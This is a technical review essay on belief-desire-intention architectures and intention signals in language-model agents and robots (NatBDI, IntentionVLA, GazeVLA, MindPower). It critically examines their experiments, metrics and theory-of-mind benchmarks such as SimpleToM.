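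Suppose the robot notices a dirty cup while heading to the shelf, and tidying up is also one of its goals. The program generates the option of clearing the cup away. But the robot can't carry both the cup and the phone, so a filter like the one Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed rejects that option, and the robot leaves the cup for later.

The designer also has to decide what makes the robot give up. Under a common rule called single-minded commitment, the agent keeps a goal until it has achieved it or believes it can't. If the phone is in the woman's bag, this plan fails, but the robot keeps the goal and looks for another plan. But if the woman says "never mind", the goal is neither achieved nor impossible, so the robot would keep going. Other versions of the rule fix this by attaching a reason to the goal (that she still wants the phone), so that the robot drops the goal when the reason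 no longer holds.

### Where a language model can go in the loop

*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) leaves the BDI loop unchanged and uses a language model as an interpreter. In one demonstration, a person asks an agent named giacomo to build a house. The language model translates the request into a formal "achieve" message, which adds a goal to giacomo's list. Giacomo's own program then holds an auction among building companies and gets the house built. The language model does not choose which plan giacomo adopts or decide when giacomo gives up.

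The weak point is the translation. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando tested a range of small models on sentences from ten domains, including a household robot. On average, the models identified the type of message 64% of the time and produced exactly the right content 25% of the time. Both were right in only 17.5% of cases. The best models did considerably better, with over 90% on message type and 45% on content, and some of the errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks. Larger models would presumably do better still. But a BDI agent commits to a mistranslated goal as firmly as to a correct one, so the system refuses a request when nothing in the agent's vocabulary is close enough to it. (The same interpreter now serves agents with bodies in three-dimensional virtual worlds, which Gatti describes in *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*.)

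NatBDI, the system that Ichida and colleagues built, uses a language model inside the loop itself, to select plans. Its beliefs are English sentences such as "this room is called the kitchen". Its plans are also in English, with conditions such as "you are in the kitchen". A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares every belief $b$ with every condition $c$. The agent can adopt a plan with conditions $C$, given beliefs $B$, if

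$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is some } b \in B \text{ such that } c \text{ follows from } b$$

A plan can contain subgoals. For example, the plan for melting water includes the line "PLAN TO get the metal pot", which makes the agent search its library for a plan to get the pot. The agent keeps unfinished goals in a stack and returns to melting the water once it has the pot. If no plan applies, a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over and picks one action at a time, for up to 50 steps.

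This fallback policy predicts actions directly, so the tests include a rough comparison of the two approaches. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science experiments, the policy scored 0.03 out of 1 on melting tasks by itself and 0.67 with 13 written plans. On the easier task of finding a non-living thing and putting it in a container, 30 plans raised the score from 0.66 to 0.98.

These gains come from added knowledge and are weak evidence about commitment. Ichida and colleagues wrote the plans after studying worked solutions supplied with the simulator, and a search program found the routes between rooms. The reinforcement-learning policy had to learn everything without this help. The agent also had only one task at a time, so no competing goal gave it a reason to abandon its plan.

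In the experiments, the loop depended heavily on the language model's judgement. With the same 13 plans, replacing the model with a smaller one cut the melting score from 0.67 to 0.33, and the smallest model scored 0.23. One wrong judgement can make the agent pick an irrelevant plan or find none, which ends the chain of subgoals.

Even the best version ran out of applicable plans in three of the nine melting tasks, in some cases because the stove was broken and no plan covered that. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) fill this kind of gap by having a language model write new plans while the BDI program is running, though someone then has to check that the plans are good.

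### An "intention" line that binds nothing

Telling a language model to write down its beliefs, desires and intention before each action is much easier than building a BDI agent. Gatti and colleagues distinguish such "BDI-inspired prompts" from BDI agents. For example, a prompted model may write "Intention: fetch the phone from the shelf" at one step, then see a dirty cup and write "Intention: clear the table" at the next. No part of the program compares the two lines or checks whether the phone still matters. The model could even write "fetch the phone" and then output the command for picking up the cup.

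To turn a stated intention into a commitment, a designer could store it outside the model, reject actions that don't belong to the plan, and ask for a new intention only when a preset condition is met. This needn't take much code. A capable model may also stick to its plan without these controls, because its earlier text is still in its context. But nothing guarantees that it will, and the only way to find out is to introduce a distraction partway through a task and see what it does.

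Few researchers have built the enforced kind of intention with learned components. Agiollo and Omicini's October 2025 survey covered 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI or similar agents. It found 62 on planning but only three on filtering intentions, including NatBDI, and none on generating options. Learned intentions were mostly implicit. Of the 17 systems listed as representing intentions, ten held them as vectors inside a network, five as text and two as probabilities. If an intention exists only as a vector, a designer can't easily check whether it conflicts with another or has changed. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) likewise reports little work on connecting language models to established BDI toolkits.

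### IntentionVLA: a short phrase before each movement

Some VLAs do output something called an intention before their motor commands. Chen and colleagues built IntentionVLA for requests that don't name the task, such as "My phone is out of battery" where a direct instruction would be "Put the phone on the charger". They recorded demonstrations in an office and added three kinds of annotation:

- **Intention reasoning:** GPT-4o looked at the image and the request and wrote a four-step analysis of what the person wanted.
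- **Spatial reasoning:** software shortened this to a sentence and added the positions of the gripper and the target object in the image, along with a coarse description of the next movement.
- **Compact reasoning:** a phrase of the form "move *direction* to *object*". The direction came from the recorded movement. The object was the thing to pick up if the gripper was empty, and the place to put it if the gripper was full.

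Chen and colleagues first trained a VLM with seven billion parameters to produce these annotations. They then froze the VLM and trained a separate action part to turn its internal representations into arm movements. When the robot runs, the VLM writes only the compact phrase, such as "move forward right to phone", and writing it takes up to 0.2 seconds. The phrase goes back into the VLM with the image and the request, and the result guides the action part.

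The request expresses a person's purpose, while the phrase gives the immediate purpose of a movement. The robot writes new phrases as it acts and is not committed to the previous one.

Chen and colleagues compared it with π0, which predicts motor commands directly, and with ECoT, which writes out a long embodied chain of thought first. All the tests used a physical arm:

| Test | Trials per model | π0 | ECoT | IntentionVLA |
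| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six tasks, direct instructions | 60 | 30.0% | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| Same tasks, indirect requests | 60 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Same tasks, indirect requests absent from training | 60 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Three tasks with new objects and new requests | 30 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Phone into a real hand | 10 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Phone into a real hand that moves | 10 | 0% | 0% | 30% |

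The 40% in the second-to-last row is what Chen and colleagues call zero-shot interaction with people. IntentionVLA succeeded in four of ten trials, and ECoT in two. "Zero-shot" here means that the robot had practised with a model of a hand and was then tested with a real one. Handing over a phone was one of its six training tasks, and it had succeeded in seven of ten trials with the model hand. Speed probably mattered when the hand moved, since ECoT took 3.41 seconds to produce an action and IntentionVLA took 0.72.

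CogACT, a fourth model and another direct predictor, gives the best evidence that indirect requests are a separate difficulty. It succeeded in 41.7% of trials with direct instructions, not far behind IntentionVLA, but in only 6.7% with indirect ones. It could evidently handle the objects, so it probably had trouble working out which one to handle. It had trained on indirect requests too, but without annotations explaining them.

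That leaves open whether IntentionVLA did better because it writes a phrase before moving or because it learned from the annotations. The comparison with π0 can't separate the two, since π0 had neither (and is a different network). ECoT had the same data in another format and wrote even more before acting, so writing something first is clearly not enough. Chen and colleagues also removed each kind of annotation in turn and repeated the 60 trials with indirect requests:

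| Training annotations | Success |
| --- | --- |
| All three kinds | 45.0% |
| Without intention reasoning | 28.3% |
| Without spatial reasoning | 31.7% |
| Without compact reasoning | 28.3% |

Removing the analysis of what the person wanted hurt performance about as much as removing object positions, so that analysis wasn't uniquely valuable. The robot never writes it out when it runs, so any benefit comes from the training data. Even the largest drop, from 27 successes to 17, falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only the compact phrase is an explicit step, and a model that never learned to write it lacks both the training data and the step. A clearer test would train on everything and then withhold the phrase when the robot runs.

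### GazeVLA: looking before reaching

People usually look at a thing before they reach for it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLA*, use this as their intention signal. Their model takes an image and an instruction, predicts the point where a person doing the task would look, and then generates the movement. If $i_t$ is that point, $o_t$ the image, $l$ the instruction, $s_t$ the position of the robot's arms and hands, and $A_t$ the next run of motor commands,

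$$\pi(A_t, i_t \mid s_t, o_t, l) = \pi(i_t \mid o_t, l)\; \pi(A_t \mid i_t, s_t, o_t, l)$$

The model first learned from over 150 million frames of first-person human video, many with eye-tracking data. It then trained on a mixture of robot demonstrations and new human ones for each task. The robot demonstrations had no gaze labels, because robots have no gaze to record. The method is attractive because the gaze point can carry over from human to robot, since their arms move differently but both have to reach the strawberry.

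A gaze point on a cupboard handle shows where a person's hand will probably go next, but not whether the person wants a mug or a plate. Li and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that modelling gaze goes beyond what people do to why they do it. The gaze point marks the immediate purpose of a movement, and the robot predicts it repeatedly as it works.

The ablation without the intention step is better controlled than the one in IntentionVLA. Li and colleagues trained a second version on the same data that predicted movements directly, and tested both on picking up fruit with a physical robot. They also tested versions that kept the intention step but had less human data:

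| Version | Familiar setting | New positions | New fruit | New background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 19/20 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| No intention step | 16/20 | 5/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 |
| No human video in the first stage | 13/20 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| No human demonstrations in the second stage | 17/20 | 3/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 |

The intention step helped in every setting, and extra demonstrations can't explain the gain. But it added only seven successes in 50 trials overall, which could be chance. The human video helped far more on this task. Removing it led to 23 fewer successes, and the model lost most of its ability to cope with anything unfamiliar.

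GazeVLA's lead over π0.5 in the main comparison may also partly reflect its extra training data. Across six tasks on physical robots, with 40 trials per task, GazeVLA beat π0.5 by 12.1 percentage points. But π0.5 learned these tasks from robot demonstrations alone, while GazeVLA also had human demonstrations, typically at least twice as many as the robot ones. In a separate test with a bottle, ten extra minutes of human demonstrations improved GazeVLA's success rate as much as 20 extra minutes of robot demonstrations did.

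Another experiment tested whether the robot uses the point it predicts. The task was to collect several pieces of fruit, and the instruction didn't say which to take first. Li and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the point it received:

| Source of the gaze point | Success |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own prediction | 65% |
| A person wearing eye-tracking glasses | 65% |
| A VLM asked to locate the relevant object | 50% |
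| None | 40% |
| Random | 25% |

As with MindClaw's belief table, the drop from 65% to 40% probably overstates what the step contributes, because the rest of the model had learned to rely on it. But the point does influence the movement. When the researchers moved it by hand to a different fruit, the robot picked up that fruit. An "intention" line in a prompt is not guaranteed to influence what the agent does.

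The step also adds little time, about 12 milliseconds on top of the 32 that direct prediction takes. The main drawback is that the robot follows the predicted gaze point even when it is wrong. If the instruction is to take the fruit on the left and the predicted gaze lands on the right, performance falls sharply. Li and colleagues can make the robot less sensitive to the point by changing the weights in training, but then correct points also help less.

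## The full chain from perception to action: MindPower

In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had one model write out beliefs, desires and an intention, in that order, before choosing its actions. By comparison, FISER names a goal before it acts, MindClaw keeps a table of beliefs, and IntentionVLA writes a short phrase before each movement. *MindPower* is the most direct test so far of a full BDI chain in an embodied agent. The trained model matched far more of the correct actions than GPT-4o did, which the researchers take as evidence that the chain helps. But they didn't train a model on the actions alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the chain.

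### Alice and the apple

In the paper's first example, Alice walks into a kitchen, puts an apple on the table and leaves. David comes in and moves the apple to the fridge. Alice then comes back and walks around. A household robot has watched all of this on video and has to produce an answer in six steps:

| Step | The correct answer for this scene |
| --- | --- |
| Perception | Alice put the apple on the table and left. David moved it to the fridge. Alice came back and is walking around. |
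| Belief | Alice is looking for the apple. She thinks it is on the table, but it is in the fridge. |
| Desire | To help Alice get the apple, and to resolve the mismatch between her belief and the facts |
| Intention | To take the apple out of the fridge and hand it to her |
| Decision | To correct her false belief by opening the fridge and giving her the apple |
| Action | `walk(fridge)`, `open(fridge)`, `pick(apple)`, `walk(Alice)` |

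MindPower calls this chain "robot-centric" because the robot has to reason about its own mental states as well as Alice's. Most earlier theory-of-mind benchmarks test only reasoning about the people in the scene.

The labels are a little misleading because the robot infers Alice's goal under "belief", while "desire" and "intention" describe only the robot. The belief step contains the robot's own belief (the apple is in the fridge), its belief about Alice's belief (she thinks it's on the table) and its guess about what she wants (the apple). The prompt for untrained models also requires the desire to be about helping the person, which leaves little to work out at that step.

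The intention and the decision are nearly the same sentence here. The model also writes the intention only once, after the video has ended, so MindPower can test whether a model forms a sensible plan but not whether it keeps to that plan.

### How the researchers made 590 scenarios

The dataset has 590 videos from VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld, set in eight apartments with 16 different human characters. It covers two tasks. In false-belief correction, which makes up 390 of the scenarios, someone is wrong about where an object is, as Alice is. In the other 200, the robot has to infer a goal that nobody states and then help to achieve it:

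- In 17 scenarios, a wheelchair user or a small child can't do something alone. In one example, a man in a wheelchair keeps changing direction in front of a fire hydrant, and the robot should move the hydrant out of his way.
- In 96, the clue is in the objects. Someone who puts a carrot on a cutting board and starts searching the kitchen probably wants a knife, and someone who was reading when the lights went out probably wants a candle.
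- In 87, the clue is in a conversation.

For the false-belief task, the researchers gave GPT-4o an object, two or three locations and a template, and it wrote a story to fit. One character puts the object in the first place, one or two others move it, and somebody returns to the first place and looks around. (Another 37 scenarios in the dataset come from MuMA-ToM, with a search added at the end.)

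One of the template's printed examples doesn't work because the character who goes looking has no false belief to correct. Jake puts some perfume on the bathroom counter, Sarah moves it to a desk, and Mark moves it to a coffee table. Mark then goes to the bathroom and looks in the cabinet, even though he just put the perfume on the coffee table himself. The researchers may have fixed stories like this later, since people wrote the six-step answers by hand and GPT-4o then checked them.

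In some scenes the camera doesn't show where the object ended up, and the correct response is to remind the returning person that someone has moved it. This is a sensible way to handle incomplete information, but the published list of robot actions has no verb for speaking, so it isn't clear what the action step should contain.

A more serious problem is that the template allows a shortcut. In a typical false-belief story, a robot can find the right plan by always bringing the moved object to the person who came back. The robot has to track the object, but not what anyone believes or wants. In the apple story, this rule sends the robot to the fridge and then to Alice, even if it doesn't know that she expects to find the apple on the table. MindPower acknowledges that its model can act correctly after misreading the start of a scene if it gets the object's final location right.

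It also helps that the robot in MindPower, unlike the one in MindHelper, watches the whole video and then always has something to do.

### Two stages of training

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with seven billion parameters. They randomly assigned 80% of the scenarios to training and the other 20%, about 118, to testing. They gave the model 32 frames from each video.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model went through the training examples five times and learned to reproduce the written answers, with all six steps. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to the same video, and each received a reward:

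$$R = R_{\text{Mind}} + R_{\text{Format}}$$

The format reward is 1 if the six steps appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. The other part, Mind-Reward, measures how closely the answer matches the annotated one. To calculate it, the researchers had another language model, Qwen3-Max, turn the sentences into short symbolic statements. In the apple example, the belief about Alice might become `human_believes(apple on table)`, and the intention might become `fetch(apple, from=fridge, to=Alice)`. The reward then combines three comparisons:

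$$R_{\text{Mind}} = 0.2\, R_{\text{atomic}} + 0.3\, R_{\text{local}} + 0.5\, R_{\text{global}}$$

The atomic term concerns individual statements, the local term concerns short runs of them, and the global term concerns the sequence as a whole.

Training then compares each answer with the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Once the model has learned the format, all eight answers get the same extra point for it. Subtracting the mean cancels that point, so only agreement with the annotation still affects $A_i$.

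Rewarding agreement with the annotation is reasonable if the annotation is good, but agreement isn't the same as helping. If the model thought of a better way to get the apple to Alice than the annotator did, it would receive a lower reward.

### Scoring the apple plan by hand

The researchers score the action step in two ways. Action correctness is the percentage of the reference actions that appear anywhere in the model's answer. The other is "success rate" (SR), the overlap measure that MindHelper later adopted:

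$$SR = \frac{2R_1 + 3R_2 + 5R_L}{10}$$

Here $R_1$ is the overlap in single actions and $R_2$ is the overlap in pairs of neighbouring actions. $R_L$ is based on the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, even if other actions come between them. All three come from *ROUGE* (2004), a package for grading automatic summaries by comparing them with human-written ones.

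The calculation below assumes that a whole action such as `open(fridge)` counts as one unit and that the three terms measure recall, the share of the reference that the answer reproduces. Recall fits the name ROUGE, which is short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", but MindPower's definition of the score doesn't specify it.

Suppose the model leaves out the step of opening the fridge and outputs `walk(fridge)`, `pick(apple)`, `walk(Alice)`. The output contains three of the four reference actions, so $R_1$ is 3/4. The reference has three neighbouring pairs, and only the last, `pick(apple)` followed by `walk(Alice)`, appears in the output, so $R_2$ is 1/3. The three actions are in the right order, so $R_L$ is 3/4.

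$$SR = \frac{2 \times 0.75 + 3 \times 0.333 + 5 \times 0.75}{10} = 0.625$$

The plan scores 0.625 out of 1, but the robot can't carry it out because the fridge is shut and the plan doesn't include opening it. Some of GPT-3's plans failed in Huang and colleagues' early experiments because of the same kind of omission.

Some users of ROUGE report F-scores instead, which combine recall with precision (the share of the answer that is in the reference) and so penalise extra actions. Here are both versions for four possible answers:

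| Answer | Does Alice get the apple? | Action correctness | SR with recall | SR with F-scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reference plan | Almost. The robot walks to her but never hands it over. | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same plan without `open(fridge)` | No | 75% | 0.625 | 0.72 |
| The reference plan, plus closing the fridge and giving her the apple | Yes | 100% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| The reference plan in reverse order | No | 100% | 0.325 | 0.325 |

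By F-score, the plan that fails at the fridge door scores slightly higher than the only plan that explicitly puts the apple in Alice's hand. Action correctness ignores order, so a plan with the correct actions in reverse order gets a full score. Neither measure distinguishes an omission that makes the plan fail from a harmless one.

A good plan can also score low because its wording differs from the reference plan's. In the scene that *MindPower* uses to demonstrate the trained model, a man in a wheelchair can't reach something on the kitchen counter. The model's plan and the reference plan would help him in the same way, but one calls the object a cup and the other calls it a glass. Unless the scoring software treats the two words as equivalent, at most half of the actions match.

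### Prompting GPT-4o with and without the chain

The best evidence for the chain comes from an experiment that involved no training. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three different prompts. In all three, it had to write a one-sentence decision and then a list of actions. What came before the decision varied:

| Prompt | Text before the decision | Worked examples in the printed prompt | Action correctness |
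| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The MindPower chain | Description of events, belief, desire, intention | Two | 2.91% |
| Direct output | None | Two | 0.82% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning in any form | None | 0.90% |

GPT-4o's scores for the written decision also fell without the chain, by 1.24 and 4.89 points.

This is the right kind of comparison because the model stays the same and only the reasoning changes. If the chain helped only by giving GPT-4o more room to think, the ordinary reasoning in the third prompt should have helped too, but it barely did. The direct prompt also includes a decision such as "Open the dishwasher and give the mug to David", so the chain's benefit doesn't come merely from stating a plan before listing the actions.

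The result is still weaker than it looks, partly because GPT-4o matched so few actions. Even with the chain, it missed 97% of the reference actions. If the researchers used the 118 test scenarios and a typical reference plan has about five actions, GPT-4o matched roughly 17 actions with the chain and 5 with each of the other prompts. Chance matches in a few scenarios could account for much of that difference.

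The prompts differ in their worked examples as well as in the type of reasoning. The chain prompt has two, including a false-belief story in which David leaves a mug on a table and Mia puts it in the dishwasher. That story demonstrates the plan that most of the benchmark requires. The direct prompt has the same two stories with shorter answers, but the printed prompt for ordinary reasoning has no examples. GPT-4o was therefore never tested with both free-form reasoning and worked examples, and that combination might have done as well as the chain.

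The chain also begins with a description of what happened, which the direct prompt lacks. In Yi and colleagues' tests, turning the story into a list of events accounted for most of GPT-4o's improvement, and the same could be true here. A test that kept the description and removed only the belief, desire and intention would show whether the mental states add anything.

The chain was at a disadvantage in one respect, because its prompt suggests `next_to(object)` for approaching something, while the direct prompt suggests `walk(object)`, the command used in the reference plans. In the wheelchair scene, GPT-4o wrote `next_to(refrigerator)`. That action was wrong anyway, because the man wasn't trying to reach the refrigerator, but in other scenes GPT-4o could have lost points for choosing the right action and writing it as `next_to`. The experiment therefore gives some support to the chain as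 a way of prompting GPT-4o, but doesn't show which part of the chain matters.

### What training changed

Training had a much larger effect than prompting. The table gives the main results, including those for people who did the same task. Decision similarity measures how close the written decision is in meaning to the reference, from 0 to 100. The consistency score is a grade out of ten for the whole chain.

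| | Action correctness | SR | Decision similarity | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned, video input | 0.22% | 0.29% | 26.56 | 6.07 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.40% | 0.28% | 24.68 | 6.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.48% | 8.50% | 43.84 | 8.78 |
| Both stages | 15.40% | 11.75% | 47.12 | 8.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.91% | 1.82% | 34.35 | 8.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.35% | 1.38% | 34.57 | 8.72 |
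| People | 26.26% | 19.37% | 56.66 | 8.19 |

The abstract of *MindPower* highlights its seven-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-4o of 12.77 points on decisions and 12.49 on actions. The result is impressive for a model of that size, but the model had trained on several hundred answers in exactly the style that earns high scores on the test, while GPT-4o had only a prompt with two examples.

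Some of the gain must come from learning that style. Three of the other open models scored zero on both action measures in at least one setting because they wrote commands such as `identify()` and `scan()`, which the robot can't execute. A model that learns to write `walk` and `pick`, and to use the dataset's names for objects, will score higher even if it understands people no better.

The scores for people support the same conclusion. People matched only 26% of the reference actions, probably because they chose different but equally good actions or described the same ones differently. On decisions, they scored well above the trained model in similarity of meaning, but the model scored higher on BERTScore, which compares texts word by word (40.17 against 34.55). The model had been trained to write like the annotators, and BERTScore may reward that.

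Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing, probably because the untuned model hardly ever produced a correct action, so the reward had little to reinforce. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with the same reward raised action correctness from 10.48% to 15.40%. This gain is less certain than the earlier one. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across scenarios, each average over 118 scenarios has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the 4.9-point gain could partly be due to chance.

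The second stage also trained the model on a reward very similar to the test measure. Mind-Reward gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to single statements, short runs and the whole sequence, and the success score gives the same weights to single actions, neighbouring pairs and the longest shared series. This is a legitimate way to train a model, but it makes a higher score weaker evidence that the model gives better help.

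### The missing action-only model

The gain from supervised fine-tuning could have come from the chain, from the several hundred correct plans in the training examples, or from both, since the untuned model had been trained on neither. *MindPower* treats the gain as a sign that the chain improves the model's reasoning and decisions, but that doesn't follow. A model trained on the same videos and plans, without the mental states, might have reached 5%, 10% or 15%, and only the 5% result would be good evidence for the chain.

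There is some reason to take the higher figures seriously. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained text models from the same Qwen2.5 family on stories about who knows where an object is. One version learned only to give the right answer. Another learned by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning first, with a reward for the correct format and the correct answer. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model:

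| Test | Untuned, reasoning in the prompt | Trained to reason first | Trained on answers alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hi-ToM | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| ExploreToM | 59.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% |

Training on answers alone gave better results on all three, though the two methods were about equal with a variant of the model that accepts longer inputs. If Lu and colleagues had tested only the version that reasons first, the reasoning would have seemed to explain a gain of 20 or 30 points.

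MindPower's chain may still be useful despite this result. The questions had short answers, whereas a robot needs a plan, and the researchers never gave the models worked-out beliefs and desires to learn from. Naming the task first did improve the actions of Wan and colleagues' small network. Explicit reasoning could help or hurt in a new setting, so the control is worth running.

Because GPT-4o wrote many of the stories from a few templates and the scenarios were split randomly into training and test sets, the test contains new combinations of objects and rooms but few new kinds of situation. Scores on such a test can also overstate how well a model generalizes. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 text model on Hi-ToM, where templates generate stories about people moving objects between rooms.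 Accuracy on new Hi-ToM questions was 82.9%, compared with 44.4% for the untrained model with chain-of-thought prompting. On OpenToM, which has similar problems in differently written stories, accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

The trained model also did better on the hardest Hi-ToM questions than on the easiest. It correctly answered 94% of questions about what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks, and 73% of questions about what one person thinks. Someone who had learned to reason about beliefs would show the opposite pattern. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned statistical patterns in the dataset. MindPower's model could have done the same, for example by learning to fetch whatever moved last. Testing on a random split can't reveal this. A better test would keep one template, or one type of hidden goal, entirely out of training.

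The missing comparison would not be hard to run. With the same 472 or so training scenarios, the researchers could train:

- a model that outputs only the actions
- a model that describes the events and then outputs the actions
- a model that writes the full chain

In the second stage, Mind-Reward covers the whole chain, so any improvement in a model's actions may come from the reward for actions alone. Comparing it with a reward based only on actions would show whether rewarding the beliefs and intentions adds anything.

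Robotics researchers do run controls like these. In *Act with Intent* (2026), GR00T N1.7, a VLA, learns during training from a teacher model's description of the intent behind a robot's behaviour. In one fixed set of simulated tasks, the version trained with intent succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for an action-only version. A control that learned from information about the future instead reached 68.0%, so part of the gain comes from having an extra training signal, whatever it contains. The intent version also routed information through the network differently, so even the remaining 8 points may not be entirely due to intent. Because "intent" here refers to the robot's own behaviour rather than to what a person wants, the study can't settle the question for MindPower, but a reader would need the same three-way comparison to judge MindPower's chain.

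### A consistency score on which models beat people

The trained model came first on one measure, the consistency score, with 8.87 out of 10. People scored 8.19, lower than both Gemini models in the study. GPT-4o assigned these scores by comparing each answer with the reference and judging whether the steps followed from one another, whether the reasoning was complete and whether it took the robot's point of view.

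A person who sees Alice wandering around the kitchen might not write that they want to help her, since it's obvious, and could lose points for leaving it out. So the results don't show that the models reason about people more consistently than people do. The grading instructions also count it as wrong if the robot only asks whether someone needs help. In a real kitchen, asking is often the best thing to do, particularly when the only sign that Alice wants the apple is that she is walking around.

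GPT-4o wrote many of the stories, checked the annotations, graded the results and was itself one of the models tested. Its grading didn't obviously favour its own answers, since they scored lower than people's. But it may well favour answers that resemble the ones GPT-4o had already approved, and the trained model had learned from those.

The consistency score is also a poor guide to action accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.72 for consistency, almost as high as the trained model, but matched only 1.35% of the reference actions. Its choice of commands probably explains some of this gap. Still, a model can evidently give a coherent account of what Alice believes and what the robot intends, yet produce a plan that scores close to zero.

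### Plans that no robot carried out

MindPower did not execute the plans in its test, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on MindHelper. In their own test, a simulator carried out the actions, and MindClaw completed about one task in seven even though it matched only 5.88% of the reference actions. A matching score can therefore understate how often a system helps. It can also overstate this, because a plan that omits only the step of opening the fridge would score well but fail.

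*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark that scores physical outcomes, gives some idea of what MindPower leaves out. The best system's success rate was 52.7% on tasks that tested what a robot remembers and decides, 39.0% on tasks that tested how well it carries out actions, and 12.0% when each physical outcome determined the next decision. MindPower's model makes all its decisions at once and gets no feedback on whether they worked.

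The researchers acknowledge that their work is limited to the homes, characters and actions that the simulators provide, and they plan to test the model on real robots. They also note that writing out six steps makes the answers longer, and they would like a later version to represent mental states without spelling them all out.

### Combining the chain with a VLA

MindPower proposes a model that would work with VLAs rather than replace them. The paper describes current VLAs as good at producing movements but "confined to action-command prediction", with no explicit reasoning about what people believe or want. MindPower's model would infer that Alice needs the apple from the fridge, and a VLA would turn that into the movements for opening the door and gripping the apple.

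MindPower argues that the planner should include mental states because VLMs otherwise jump to conclusions from the surroundings. In the wheelchair scene, GPT-4o saw a kitchen and concluded that the man wanted to open the refrigerator, and the untuned Qwen model guessed that he was hungry or thirsty. The trained model worked out that he couldn't reach something on the counter. MindPower attributes this to the way the chain separates the man's perspective from the robot's. However, GPT-4o and Qwen also answered in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions in this example, and both were wrong from the start. Answering in that format didn't help them see what the man was doing.

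MindPower reports that open models did much better in scenarios with dialogue, sometimes better than people, and concludes that current models reason well about minds mainly when someone puts the beliefs and goals into words. This is plausible, but the dataset has 87 such scenarios, so a random test set would contain only about 17.

A VLA might even compensate for some faulty plans. If the planner omits `open(fridge)`, a VLA told to get the apple from the fridge may open the door anyway, because its training demonstrations included closed doors. But the experiments didn't include a VLA, either as a baseline or as a controller. The "direct output" in the GPT-4o comparison came from a language model writing symbolic commands, a different task from producing motor commands. Testing whether the chain improves a robot's behaviour would require giving the same VLA instructions from a planner that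 writes out mental states and from one that doesn't, then comparing how often Alice gets the apple.

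## Why a correctly inferred mental state may not lead to the right action

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote coherent accounts of what Alice believed but matched almost none of MindPower's reference actions, partly because it used the wrong commands. Written-question tests avoid that problem because the model only has to pick an answer. Many models still recognise that someone doesn't know a fact, then predict that the person will act as if they knew it.

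Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measure the problem as a difference between two scores:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy at recognising mental states} - \text{accuracy at using them}$$

"Using" a mental state here means predicting what the person will do or judging whether their actions made sense. Choosing a robot's own action is a different task, but it often depends on such a prediction. For example, if a robot predicts that the man will look for his mug in the dishwasher, it has no reason to help him.

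### Mary and the mouldy chips

Mary takes a can of Pringles from a supermarket shelf and heads for the till. The chips inside are mouldy. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, collected 1,147 two-sentence stories like this one and asked three questions about each:

| Question | Right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Is Mary likely to know that the chips are mouldy? | No |
| Will she pay for them or report the mould? | Pay |
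| She paid. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model must infer that nobody can see into a closed can. The newest version of the paper, from 2026, covers 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
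| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Llama-3.1-405B's score of 10% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. It called the person's action unreasonable nine times out of ten, which suggests that it judged Mary by what the reader knows. The wording may partly explain the low score, since buying mouldy food does sound unreasonable, but Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three of the models, and none scored above 30%. People who answered questions about 50 of the stories showed a much smaller drop.

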